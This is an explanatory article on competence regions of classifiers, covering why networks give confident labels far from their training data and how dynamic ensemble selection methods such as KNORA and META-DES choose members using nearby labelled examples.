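# Competence regions of classifiers: why inputs outside them are misclassified with confidence, and how ensembles guard against it

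## What a competence region is

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A computer usually learns the rule from training data, which consists of examples that already have the correct labels. A classifier's competence region is the set of inputs on which its probability of being right exceeds a chosen level. Outside that region, the classifier still returns a label that looks the same as any other.

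Engineers try to estimate where a classifier's competence region ends so that a system can abstain or choose between classifiers. A system abstains when it gives no label and passes the input to a person or another system. An ensemble is a group of classifiers whose outputs a system combines. When its members have different competence regions, the system can use each member only for the inputs that member is likely to classify correctly.

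### Definitions and a worked example

Suppose a machine sorts parts into class A and class B using two sensor readings, x1 and x2. The readings are the features, and each part corresponds to a point (x1, x2) in a plane called the feature space. An image classifier's feature space may have many thousands of dimensions, but the definitions are the same.

In the training data, the class A parts cluster around (0, 0) and the class B parts around (4, 0). The two classes are equally common, and each reading independently follows a bell curve around its centre with a standard deviation of 1. The second reading, x2, has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The classifier uses only x1, and labels a part A if x1 is below 2 and B if it is above 2. The line x1 = 2 is its decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's label changes.

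Most classifiers also output a confidence, the probability that the classifier itself attaches to the label it gives. For these two clusters Bayes' rule supplies the formula. At any point, class A is exp(4(2 − x1)) times as likely as class B, so the confidence in the label is

1 / (1 + exp(−4·|x1 − 2|)).

This is 0.5 on the decision boundary, 0.98 one unit away from it and 0.9997 at the centre of either cluster.

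Competence is a different probability. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x. Its competence at x is

c(x) = P(true label = f(x), given that the input is x),

and its competence region at level t is the set of all x with c(x) > t. As long as the parts keep coming from the same two clusters, competence and confidence coincide in this example, because the confidence formula uses the true distribution. At t = 0.9 the region then consists of everything more than about 0.55 from the decision boundary, that is, x1 below 1.45 or above 2.55. The competence boundary, the edge of the region, is therefore a pair of lines, with the decision boundary running midway between them. A stricter level of 0.99 moves the two lines out to 0.85 and 3.15.

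The user chooses the level. Shah (2021), in *Competence region estimation for black-box surrogate models*, also leaves this choice open, defining a model's competence as the range of data over which it "performs as desired". Shah studies surrogate models, which stand in for a physical system that is expensive to test, so the idea does not depend on labels. ALICE, a method for estimating competence discussed later, also generalises the definition, replacing "right" with "off by less than a chosen tolerance".

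Competence depends on where the inputs come from as well as on the classifier. Suppose that on the night shift the machine receives only class A parts. With the same classifier, competence at x1 = 1.9 rises from 0.60 to 1 because the label A is now always correct, and competence at x1 = 2.1 falls from 0.60 to 0 because the label there is now always wrong. The description of a competence region is therefore incomplete unless it states the source of the inputs, and an estimate made on one source may fail on another.

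When the input completely determines the true label, as a clear photograph of a cat nearly does, the classifier is either right or wrong at each point, so c(x) can only be 1 or 0. An estimate between those values requires averaging over similar inputs, such as the labelled examples nearest to x. How similar they must be is a judgement, and the estimated competence can change with it.

### Training data, accuracy and confidence

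In the sorting example, the competence region can differ from the part of the feature space where the training data lay and from the part where the classifier is confident. Those two parts can also differ from each other, and it is easy to confuse either with the competence region.

An input can resemble the training data and still lie outside the competence region. The first example is the strip between x1 = 1.45 and x1 = 2.55. About 7% of the training examples lie in it, but the classifier gets about a quarter of the parts there wrong, and these mistakes make up three quarters of all its errors. More training data would not help, because the two clusters overlap there and the boundary is already in the best place, at x1 = 2.

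Suppose a new supplier delivers class A parts that read −6 on the first sensor. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data, and they lie six standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre. The classifier labels them A and is right every time. A system that abstained on every unfamiliar input would lose these correct answers. But the training data did not guarantee that they would be correct. If the parts at −6 had belonged to class B, the classifier would still have labelled them A with the same confidence.

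A wiring fault is enough to make the classifier confident but inaccurate. If the first sensor sticks at 12, parts of both classes arrive at x1 = 12, and the classifier labels all of them B. Its confidence is within 10^-17 of 1, but its competence is one half. The opposite happens on the night shift, when the classifier is always right at x1 = 1.9 but has a confidence of only 0.60.

The user of a classifier may know only its confidence, which comes with every answer. Measuring competence requires true labels, and the training data may be unavailable. Shah points out that a model's competence depends mainly on the amount and distribution of its training data and on the type of model, and that developers typically keep this information confidential. An organisation that takes over a model from another therefore has to infer the competence region by running trials or studying the model's outputs.

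### Origins in the combination of classifiers

The idea that each classifier has its own region grew out of attempts in the 1970s to make several classifiers work together. In *Decision processes by a collection of decision rules in pattern-recognition problems*, Rastrigin and Érenshtein (1975), working in Riga, aimed to improve recognition by having a group of decision rules reach the answer, and applied the approach to simulated and real problems. A short book on their method of collective recognition followed in 1981. *A survey of multiple classifier systems as hybrid systems* (Woźniak, Graña and Corchado, 2014) describes the method as dividing the feature space into parts, then assigning to each part the classifier that is most accurate there. A new input goes to the classifier for the part it falls in.

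Dasarathy and Sheela (1979), in *A composite classifier system design*, developed a similar arrangement in the United States. They combined classifiers of different types and divided the problem space to give each its "domain of deployment". According to Woźniak and colleagues, they used a linear classifier and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. They identified the part of the feature space where the two disagree, and used the nearest-neighbour classifier there and the linear classifier everywhere else. This saved a good deal of computation, because a linear classifier needs only a quick calculation, while a nearest-neighbour classifier has to search its stored examples.

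In the sorting example, the two classifiers would disagree mostly in a strip around x1 = 2. Switching between them there would gain nothing because the straight line is already optimal, but it could help where the best boundary bends. Disagreement is also an incomplete guide to competence. When the first sensor sticks at 12, the nearest stored examples all belong to class B, so both classifiers output B and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

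Surveys disagree on who first proposed selecting between classifiers. Woźniak and colleagues credit the 1979 paper and say that Rastrigin and Érenshtein developed the same idea independently in 1981. Gorodetsky and Serebryakov say in their Russian survey, *Methods and algorithms of the collective recognition* (2006), that Rastrigin and Érenshtein of Riga introduced both the idea and the name "competence" more than two decades before the papers that Western authors usually cite. Rastrigin and Érenshtein's 1975 abstract is about collective decisions and does not mention separate regions, so the main evidence for the earlier date is the Russian survey.

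Gorodetsky and Serebryakov also define the region differently from the definition above, as the part of the feature space where a classifier does better than the other members of the ensemble. Unlike a fixed level of competence, this relative standard can include inputs where the classifier does poorly and exclude inputs where it does well. If two members have competences of 0.55 and 0.52 at some input, the input belongs to the first member's region, although neither does much better than a coin toss. If the competences are 0.97 and 0.95, the input lies outside the second member's region, although that member is nearly always right. A relative standard is enough for choosing between members, but it gives no reason to abstain, because some member is always the best available.

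Researchers later used machine learning to find competence regions. In one scheme that Gorodetsky and Serebryakov describe, each classifier has a "referee", a second program that learns where the classifier succeeds. The designers test the classifier on labelled examples, then train the referee on which ones it got right and which it got wrong. For a new input, each referee estimates the probability that its classifier is right, and the system follows the classifier with the highest estimate. If the classifiers are decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes-or-no tests, no separate training is necessary, because every input ends in one of the tree's final branches and the designers know each branch's accuracy from testing.

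This design lets engineers add a classifier without retraining the old ones, since the new one needs only its own region. But the selection can succeed only on inputs that at least one member classifies correctly. Gorodetsky and Serebryakov complain that none of the work they reviewed on such schemes addressed how to ensure that the regions together cover the whole feature space.

Other researchers assign the region in advance. Dorogov and Shestopalov (2008), in *Алгоритмы синтеза коллективных нейросетевых классификаторов* (algorithms for building collective neural-network classifiers), define it as the set of inputs on which an ensemble member operates. The member gives no answer outside it. To find these regions, they looked for groups of examples in which the features correlate consistently, then trained small neural networks on each group.

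The data consisted of 214 objects in 118 classes, with 56 features. A baseline of three classifying networks made errors on up to 70% of the training examples. With assigned regions and 277 classifying networks, the error fell below 1%. Both figures come from the examples on which the networks had trained, and the only further test added random noise to those same examples. With more networks than objects, a good fit is unsurprising, and it doesn't show how well the ensemble would classify new inputs.

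Dorogov and Shestopalov call each weight in the vote a coefficient of reliability, but they compute it as the share of a class's examples that fall inside the member's region. A member could therefore cover most of a class, and so have a large weight, while often being wrong about that class. The regions are also difficult to draw. In *Method of Competent Area Construction for Collective Neural Network Classifier*, Dorogov and Lesnykh say the main problem is that no reliable test exists for whether the data inside a region are homogeneous.

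### Other meanings of the term

Much of the later literature is about dynamic selection, which means choosing which ensemble members decide the label of each input. In these papers "region of competence" usually means the input's neighbourhood, the labelled examples nearest to it, on which the system checks how well each member does. For the sorting machine, the seven labelled parts closest to (1.9, 0) would be such a region. It depends on the input and is the same for every member, whereas a competence region is defined for a particular classifier and doesn't change with the input. Woźniak and colleagues also use "region of competence" for a fixed part of the feature space to which one classifier is permanently assigned, which is closer to what Rastrigin and Érenshtein meant.

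"Domain of competence" can also refer to the range of whole data sets on which a classifier outperforms others. In *Data Complexity Analysis for Classifier Combination* (2001), Tin Kam Ho observed that a classifier's performance depends strongly on the data, and that nobody had fully explained why combinations of classifiers succeed on some problems and fail on others. Ho proposed describing the geometry of whole data sets, for instance how far their classes overlap, and using the descriptions to guide the choice of method. In *On Classifier Domains of Competence* (2004), Ester Bernadó-Mansilla and Ho compared six popular classifiers in a space whose coordinates are measures of data complexity, and asked where in that space each one dominates.

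Each point in Ho's space is an entire classification problem, so all the parts the sorting machine ever handles would together make up one point. Bernadó-Mansilla and Ho found that the simplest methods were best at the extremes, nearest-neighbour classifiers on the easiest problems and linear classifiers on the hardest. Ensembles performed well across a wider range of problems, and similarly to one another. These findings can help an engineer choose a learning method before training, but not decide whether to trust the label of one part with a reading of 12.

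The two meanings are sometimes conflated. Woźniak and colleagues cite David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single type of classifier is best for every task, and infer that each type has its own domain of competence. They describe ensembles as attempts to select the locally best model from a pool. But the theorem concerns performance across different tasks, and does not imply that the members of one ensemble, trained for one task, will be strong in different parts of the same feature space. Whether they are depends on the members and the data, and finding out requires labelled examples from each part of the space.

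## Why a classifier answers confidently outside its region

When the sorting machine's first sensor stuck at 12, the classifier labelled every part B with near-certainty, although only half of them were B. Most classifiers can fail this way, for two reasons. Their confidence can grow with an input's distance from the decision boundary, even where there were no training examples. They also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, even when the right one isn't on it.

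### Confidence far from the training data

In the sorting example, Bayes' rule supplied the exact confidence formula. A classifier that learns from examples has to estimate how steeply confidence should rise on either side of the boundary, and the usual penalty on large weights makes the estimate gentler. Suppose that training puts the boundary in the right place, at x1 = 2, but produces the score

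s(x) = 2(x1 − 2),

which is half as steep as the exact formula. The classifier labels a part B if the score is positive and A if it is negative, with confidence 1 / (1 + exp(−|s|)).

At (0, 0), the centre of the class A cluster, the score is −4 and the confidence is 98.2%. At (0, 30), thirty standard deviations from that centre, the score and confidence are the same because the formula ignores x2. At (40, 0), far beyond the class B cluster, the score is 76 and the confidence is within one part in 10^33 of 100%. The formula depends only on the distance to the line x1 = 2, which is 2 for the first two points and 38 for the third, and contains no information about where the training examples were.

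Large networks have a similar weakness. An image classifier converts a picture into a list of features and uses them to compute a probability for each class. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that at any given input, confidence responds, to a first approximation, to movement in only one direction of the feature space. ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, has 768 features, so small movements in the other 767 directions leave its confidence almost unchanged. The sensitive direction varies from input to input, so the network doesn't permanently ignore any feature, unlike the sorting classifier, which always ignores x2.

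Shin and Kim tested whether the neglected directions carry useful information by combining confidence with a measure of how typical an input's features are of the predicted class. The combination separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains were small where confidence alone worked well. Two versions of ViT-B/16 improved by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points on the usual measure of separation, so in these models confidence already contained most of the information about errors that the features could provide.

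### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of neural networks, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, this function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The final step, called softmax, turns the class scores f_1, …, f_K into probabilities by giving class k the value exp(f_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

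Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. According to the theorem, the probability of one of the classes then tends to 1 for almost every x. The theorem requires that inputs can be arbitrarily large, and that no two classes have scores with identical coefficients in any of the regions described below. Hein and colleagues consider the second condition very weak because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it unless its output is constant.

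The proof begins with the fact that each ReLU unit either passes its input on or blocks it. As long as the pattern of passing and blocking stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the score of class k for an input x is v_k·x + a_k. Because the number of units is finite, the number of patterns is too. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides.

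Each region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.

In that last region the score of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k. Let m be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over another class l is

α(v_m − v_l)·x + a_m − a_l,

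which grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on such leads. The probability of class m is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes, and it tends to 1 as the leads grow. Each further step of the same length along the ray multiplies the odds in favour of m by the same factor. For the sorting classifier, one more unit of x1 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. Training set that slope near the clusters, and there were no examples further out to correct it.

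The sorting classifier is the simplest case of the theorem, with a single region, and it shows why the result holds only for "almost every" ray. Along the ray from the origin through (0, 30), the difference between the two class scores is constant, so confidence stays at 98.2%. A slightly tilted ray, through (1, 30), crosses the decision boundary at (2, 60), and at (40, 1200) the classifier is practically certain of B. A ray in a random direction has zero probability of being an exception.

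Adjusting the output afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant. Dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at (40, 0) to 99.95%, but the confidence at (400, 0) is still practically 100%. A rule that abstains when confidence is low therefore accepts both points. Hein and colleagues also proved that other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of functions that peak at training examples and fade with distance, so all classes become almost equally probable far from the data.

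Another approach, a Bayesian one, keeps the ReLU network but averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that even an approximation that takes little computation prevents confidence from rising to 100%. Later that year, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, by the same three researchers, reported that such networks can still be overconfident far from the training data. The variance of their scores grows with the square of the distance, so the typical spread grows only as fast as the scores, and confidence can level off at a high value. The paper's correction makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, so the spread outgrows the scores and the class probabilities approach equality.

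### What trained networks do

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on image classifiers of the time. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by a growing factor, and the network always reached 99.9% confidence eventually. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images were not valid pictures because their pixel values fell outside the allowed range. But when the researchers forced the values back into range, the networks were still over 95% confident on more than 98% of the images.

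Without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but still far above the 10% that an uninformed guess among ten classes would justify. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Its confidence on noise dropped to 10%, but on photographs of objects from other classes it was still 76%. For the digit network, the same training raised the median scaling factor from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15, which is still finite, as the theorem requires.

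Newer networks often use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as GELU, but this alone does not stop the scores from growing. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but a network combines units that face in opposite directions, and the outputs of 14 of the networks grew without limit beyond that range on both sides. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but class scores that grew this way would push softmax towards certainty.

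Normalisation layers make more difference. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of features and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the features by ten has almost no effect on the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded for every input in idealised, infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. Without the layer, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. The paper also shows that other weights can fit the training data equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs, even with the layer.

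Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, usually normalise their final features before computing scores. According to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), this keeps the features within a bounded set, so the scores cannot grow without limit. The ReLU theorem therefore does not apply to these networks. But bounded scores can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a score lead of 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

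Experiments suggest that confidence often falls as inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) examined eight data sets and found that predictions drift towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. The paper traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals because their features match the weights less well. The constants that the network adds at each layer then dominate the output. The paper also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

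This finding is compatible with the theorem. Hein and colleagues moved inputs outwards by increasing their values, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content, for example by rotating digits or replacing photographs with sketches. Confidence can also drift towards the label shares without getting close to them, as the 83% on noise shows.

Many of the remaining errors occur on inputs closer to the training data. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with confidence thresholds that accept 95% of images from known classes. A vision transformer pre-trained on a larger collection rejected every plain black, white or grey image and nearly all noise. A convolutional network without that pre-training accepted 60.5% of the images with one synthetic pattern. The natural images that caused the most errors looked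 like members of a known class. Even the best detector overall, which used distance in feature space instead of confidence, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that older tests had exaggerated the problem. In one popular collection of scenes that were supposed to contain nothing from ImageNet's classes, 59.5% of the images they sampled did contain such an object, so a confident label could well have been correct. Good results on ordinary noise don't rule out confident errors on other meaningless images. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) showed that ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 can still give near-certain labels to unrecognisable images designed to fool them.

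### A closed list of labels

The other cause of confident errors is that the correct label may be missing from the classifier's list, as with the donuts, because ImageNet has no "donut" class. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) shows this with a classifier for handwritten digits, which labels every drawing as a digit and may classify a shoe as a 2 with full confidence. Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers the confidence where they disagree, but the top prediction is still a digit.

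Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so they show only how likely each label is if one of them is correct. Suppose the sorting machine begins to receive parts of a third class, C, whose readings also cluster around (0, 0). The classifier labels a typical one A with 98.2% confidence, and it is wrong about every class C part because C is not one of its labels. These parts lie in the middle of the training data, so their distance from it would not reveal the error.

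Adding C to the list and retraining would help if the features can distinguish C from A. But in one common type of ensemble, most members can choose only from a list that omits some classes, even when the ensemble as a whole covers every class.

### Non-competent classifiers in one-vs-one schemes

One-vs-one classification trains a separate classifier for each pair of classes, using only examples of those two classes, so a problem with m classes requires m(m − 1)/2 classifiers. The approach suits methods designed for two classes, such as support vector machines, and several widely used software packages apply it by default.

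Every classifier in the ensemble votes on every input. *Dynamic classifier selection for One-vs-One strategy* (Galar, Fernández and colleagues, 2013) calls a classifier non-competent for an input if its training data did not include the input's class. An A-vs-B classifier can only answer A or B, so it is non-competent for an input of class C. With ten classes there are 45 classifiers, and only nine of them have trained on the input's class, so the other 36 are non-competent.

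Weighted voting adds up the confidences that each class receives. Suppose an input of class C produces these results, where each row shows the confidence in that class against each opponent:

| Class | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.01 | – | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | 1.15 |

Both competent classifiers favour C, but A wins because of the 0.99 from the A-vs-B classifier. An input doesn't have to resemble class A to get such a score. With the formula 2(x1 − 2), the sorting classifier gives A a score of 0.99 wherever x1 is about −0.3, including at (−0.3, 30).

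Plain majority voting, which counts only the winner of each contest, would have correctly chosen C, since C wins two contests, A one and B none. In general, if every competent classifier is right, the true class wins all m − 1 of its contests. Every other class loses to the true class, so it wins at most m − 2.

Majority voting is more fragile when a competent classifier makes a mistake. Suppose there are five classes, and the true class wins three contests with 0.90 but loses the fourth to a rival, 0.49 to 0.51. If the rival wins its other three contests with 0.60, it beats the true class by four votes to three, even though those three wins come from non-competent classifiers. Weighted voting would choose the true class, by 3.19 to 2.31. Galar and colleagues prefer weighted voting because it had proved robust with several types of classifier. They also try to remove the non-competent votes.

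### Consulting only the classes nearby

Identifying all the non-competent classifiers would require knowing the input's class, which is what the ensemble is meant to predict. Galar and colleagues therefore use the training examples nearest the input to rule out unlikely classes. They take three times as many neighbours as there are classes, so 15 for five classes, and note which classes appear among them. Only classifiers trained on two of those classes may vote. If all the neighbours belong to one class, they add more neighbours, up to twice the original number. If they still find only one class, every classifier votes as usual.

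In a five-class example with one classifier for each pair of classes, the true class c1 wins all four of its contests but loses the weighted vote to c2, 2.60 to 2.65. The input's 15 neighbours belong only to c1, c4 and c5, so only the three classifiers that compare those classes are kept, out of ten. c1 then wins with 1.45, against 1.20 for c5 and 0.35 for c4.

Galar and colleagues tested the method on 19 data sets with six kinds of ensemble member. Average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points for all six, and the gain was statistically significant for five. But in four of the comparisons, the new method also used a different voting rule. When the rule stayed the same, only three of the six gains were significant. Most of the largest gain came from two data sets, and on one of them accuracy rose from 63.6% to 84.7%. They also repeated the test after dividing the data so that training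 and test examples had more similar distributions. All six averages still rose, but only one gain was significant at the 5% level. The benefit therefore appears real but usually small.

Their later version, *DRCW-OVO* (Galar, Fernández and colleagues, 2015), lets every classifier vote but adjusts the weights. It finds the nearest examples of each class separately and gives more weight to the classes whose examples are closer, so a class that is somewhat further away loses influence but isn't excluded.

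*Improving an Ensemble of Neural Networks via a Novel Multi-class Decomposition Schema* (Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, 2022) compared distance-weighted and plain one-vs-one voting on five data sets, using small neural networks. Distance weighting raised accuracy from 71.4% to 82.7% on a protein data set and from 58.3% to 64.0% on types of glass, with smaller gains on two others. On a data set of 101 animals, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.1%. This may be because the method looked for five neighbours in each class, while the smallest animal class has only four examples.

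Alfeo and colleagues proposed another weighting, in which each classifier's weight is half the share of the five nearest neighbours that belong to its two classes. Suppose that in the three-class example above, three neighbours belong to C, one to A and one to B. The 2013 method would remove no classifiers, because all three classes are present, and A would still win. Under the new weighting, the A-vs-B classifier has a weight of 0.2 and the other two have 0.4, so the totals become 0.46 for C, 0.36 for A and 0.18 for B, and C wins.

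This weighting had the highest accuracy on all five data sets, but some of the gains may be inflated. On a data set of page-layout blocks, it raised accuracy from 84.6% with plain voting to 96.7%. About 90% of those blocks belong to one class, so always guessing that class would have beaten the plain ensemble, which suggests that the ensemble's networks were poorly trained. Galar and colleagues had reached about 95% on a sample of the same data with ordinary one-vs-one voting.

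All these methods depend on the neighbours being a good guide to the input's class. If the input is an outlier, or its class is rare, the neighbours may include no example of the true class, and the 2013 method then excludes the right answer. Galar and colleagues reply that ordinary voting would probably have been wrong about such an input too. They also acknowledge that removing classifiers can cause new errors, because the votes of the others sometimes make up for a mistake by a competent one. An input whose class is missing from the whole ensemble's list also has nearest neighbours, so the ensemble will still give it one of the listed labels.

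## Judging competence from nearby labelled examples

The one-vs-one methods use an input's neighbours to narrow down its possible classes. Dynamic selection usually uses the neighbours to test the ensemble members. If a member correctly labels the examples around an input, it will probably label the input correctly too.

The test needs a selection set of labelled examples that no member trained on, because a member can do much better on its own training examples than on new ones. For each new input, the system finds the k nearest examples in the selection set and scores each member based on which of them it labels correctly. The highest-scoring member or members then decide the input's label. Many experiments use k = 7, which gave the best results in earlier tests.

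### Four selection rules

Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, combined classifiers by estimating how accurate each one is in a small region around the input, and tested the method on five real data sets. Two of the standard rules come from this work. Write f for a member, x for the input, and x_1, …, x_k for its neighbours, with true labels y_1, …, y_k. The overall local accuracy of the member is

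(number of neighbours with f(x_i) = y_i) / k,

the share of neighbours that it labels correctly. Its local class accuracy depends on the label that it gives to the input:

(number of neighbours with f(x_i) = f(x) and y_i = f(x)) / (number of neighbours with f(x_i) = f(x)).

If the member labels the input A, its score is the share of true A's among the neighbours it labels A. Under both rules, the system uses the label from the member with the highest score.

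Ko, Sabourin and Britto (2008) noted that traditional dynamic selection had done no better than using one fixed group of members for every input. They proposed a family of rules called KNORA, for "k-nearest oracles", under which several members can vote. KNORA-Eliminate keeps only the members that label every neighbour correctly. If no member does, the usual procedure is to drop the farthest neighbour and try again. KNORA-Union gives each member one vote for every neighbour it labels correctly.

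The four rules can disagree. Suppose an ensemble has three members, M1, M2 and M3, and the input has seven neighbours, numbered from nearest to farthest. Bold letters are errors:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | unknown |
| M1 | B | A | B | B | A | **A** | A | A |
| M2 | **A** | A | **A** | B | A | B | A | B |
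| M3 | B | **B** | B | B | **B** | B | **B** | B |

The rules give these results:

| Rule | M1 | M2 | M3 | Label for the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall local accuracy | 6/7 | 5/7 | 4/7 | A |
| Local class accuracy | 3/4 | 2/2 | 4/7 | B |
| KNORA-Eliminate | kept | removed | removed | A |
| KNORA-Union | 6 votes | 5 votes | 4 votes | B, by 9 to 6 |

Local class accuracy favours M2, which labels only two neighbours B and is right about both, although two examples are little evidence. No member is right about all seven neighbours or the nearest six, but M1 is right about the nearest five, so KNORA-Eliminate uses M1 alone. Under KNORA-Union, M3 contributes four votes for B, but it labels every neighbour B, so its score shows only how common class B is nearby.

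Seven neighbours are a small sample, so luck affects all of these scores. If a member's competence is 0.7 throughout the neighbourhood and its errors are independent, it still gets all seven neighbours right 8% of the time. In an ensemble of 100 such members, about eight would pass KNORA-Eliminate's test by chance. A larger k reduces the role of luck but brings in examples from further away, where the member's competence may be different. A mislabelled neighbour can also eliminate a good member. A later section discusses this problem and a remedy called FIRE-DES.

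### Learning how to select

Each of the four rules applies a fixed formula. *META-DES* (Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a second classifier, the selector, to predict whether a given member will classify a given input correctly. The selector resembles the "referees" in earlier work on collective recognition, but a single selector serves all the members. It receives evidence about how a member performs on similar examples, not the input's own features.

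For each member and input, the selector receives 21 numbers, called meta-features. Seven record whether the member classifies each of the seven neighbours correctly, and seven more give the class probabilities it outputs for them. Another is the member's overall local accuracy. Five record whether the member is right about the five examples whose "output profiles" are most similar to the input's. An output profile is the list of labels that all the members give to an example, so two examples can have similar profiles even if they are far apart in the feature space. The last is the distance from the input to the member's decision boundary, a measure of the member's confidence.

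To train the selector, Cruz and colleagues run every member on a further set of labelled examples and keep only the examples on which the members disagree substantially, because the choice of members matters most there. Each pair of a member and an example gives one training case, consisting of the 21 numbers and whether the member was right. With 100 members, 200 of these examples give 20,000 cases, which helps when labelled data are scarce. But the 100 cases from one example are closely related, so they contain less information than 100 independent ones. The trained selector picks the members it predicts to be right, and their majority vote decides the label.

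META-DES did much better than eight older methods on some data sets. On one about liver disorders, its accuracy was 70.1%, and the next best method reached 65.2%. But a simple method, overall local accuracy, did better on two artificial data sets, with 95.2% against 91.8% for META-DES on one and 98.7% against 93.2% on the other. These data sets have only two features, so a selection set of about 250 examples covers the space densely. The seven neighbours are then very close to the input, and local accuracy may be enough to judge competence.

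A selector trained on one problem does not transfer well to another. In *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018) trained selectors on one data set and used them on another. Accuracy was lower on all 11 data sets than with a selector trained on the same problem. On sonar signals, it fell from 79.7% to 53.1%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two classes. A selector trained on all 11 data sets at once usually had an accuracy between those of the other two.

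### How close selection can come to the ideal

Researchers often compare selection methods with an "oracle", an imaginary selector that picks a correct member whenever the ensemble has one. *META-DES.Oracle* (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2018) expands the five groups of meta-features to 15. For each data set, it searches for the combination that brings the selector's predictions closest to the oracle's choices. The selected members vote with weights equal to their estimated competence.

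They demonstrated the method on an artificial problem in which two classes occupy several regions with curved edges. The ensemble had only five classifiers, each of which divides the plane with a straight line. The best was right 53.5% of the time and the others about 50%, but for 99.5% of the test inputs at least one of the five was right. META-DES reached 94.5% accuracy and META-DES.Oracle 97%, by using different lines in different places to approximate the curved boundary.

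The oracle's 99.5% is easier to achieve than it seems, because with two classes, whenever two members disagree, one of them must be right. If one member always answers A and another always answers B, the ensemble has an oracle accuracy of 100%, but choosing between them is exactly as hard as classifying the input. In the example with five lines, most of the information about the curved boundary must likewise come from the selector and the labelled examples it uses.

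An ensemble can therefore contain a correct member and still fail to select it. Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018), in *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection*, describe ensembles built so that, for each training example, at least one member is right. Rules that choose a single member still had difficulty finding a correct one. Souza and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between building the ensemble with the whole data set in view and selecting a member from only a few nearby examples.

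### The randomized reference classifier

Counting correct answers ignores how narrowly a member was right or wrong. In a two-class problem, a member that gives the true class a probability of 0.51 gets full credit, and one that gives it 0.49 gets none. Woloszynski and Kurzynski's randomized reference classifier (2010) replaces this count with a graded score.

Trajdos and Kurzynski (2016), in *A Dynamic Model of Classifier Competence*, describe a way to score an ensemble member on a labelled example. Each class gets a random variable whose mean is the probability the member gave that class. The variables follow beta distributions, a family of distributions between 0 and 1. The member's score is the probability that the true class's variable is the largest. With two classes, a member that gives the true class a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as that probability rises.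 The score therefore depends on the member's confidence, and a confident wrong answer scores lower than a hesitant one.

The next step extends these scores from the selection set to every possible input. Trajdos and Kurzynski (2021), in *Building an Ensemble of Classifiers via Randomized Models of Ensemble Members*, use a weighted average over the whole selection set:

c(x) = Σ c(x_i) exp(−d_i²) / Σ exp(−d_i²),

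where c(x_i) is the member's score on example i and d_i is the distance from x to that example. The weights fall smoothly with distance, so the method does not need a value for k. Members that score above 1/m, the success rate of random guessing among m classes, vote with weights equal to their scores.

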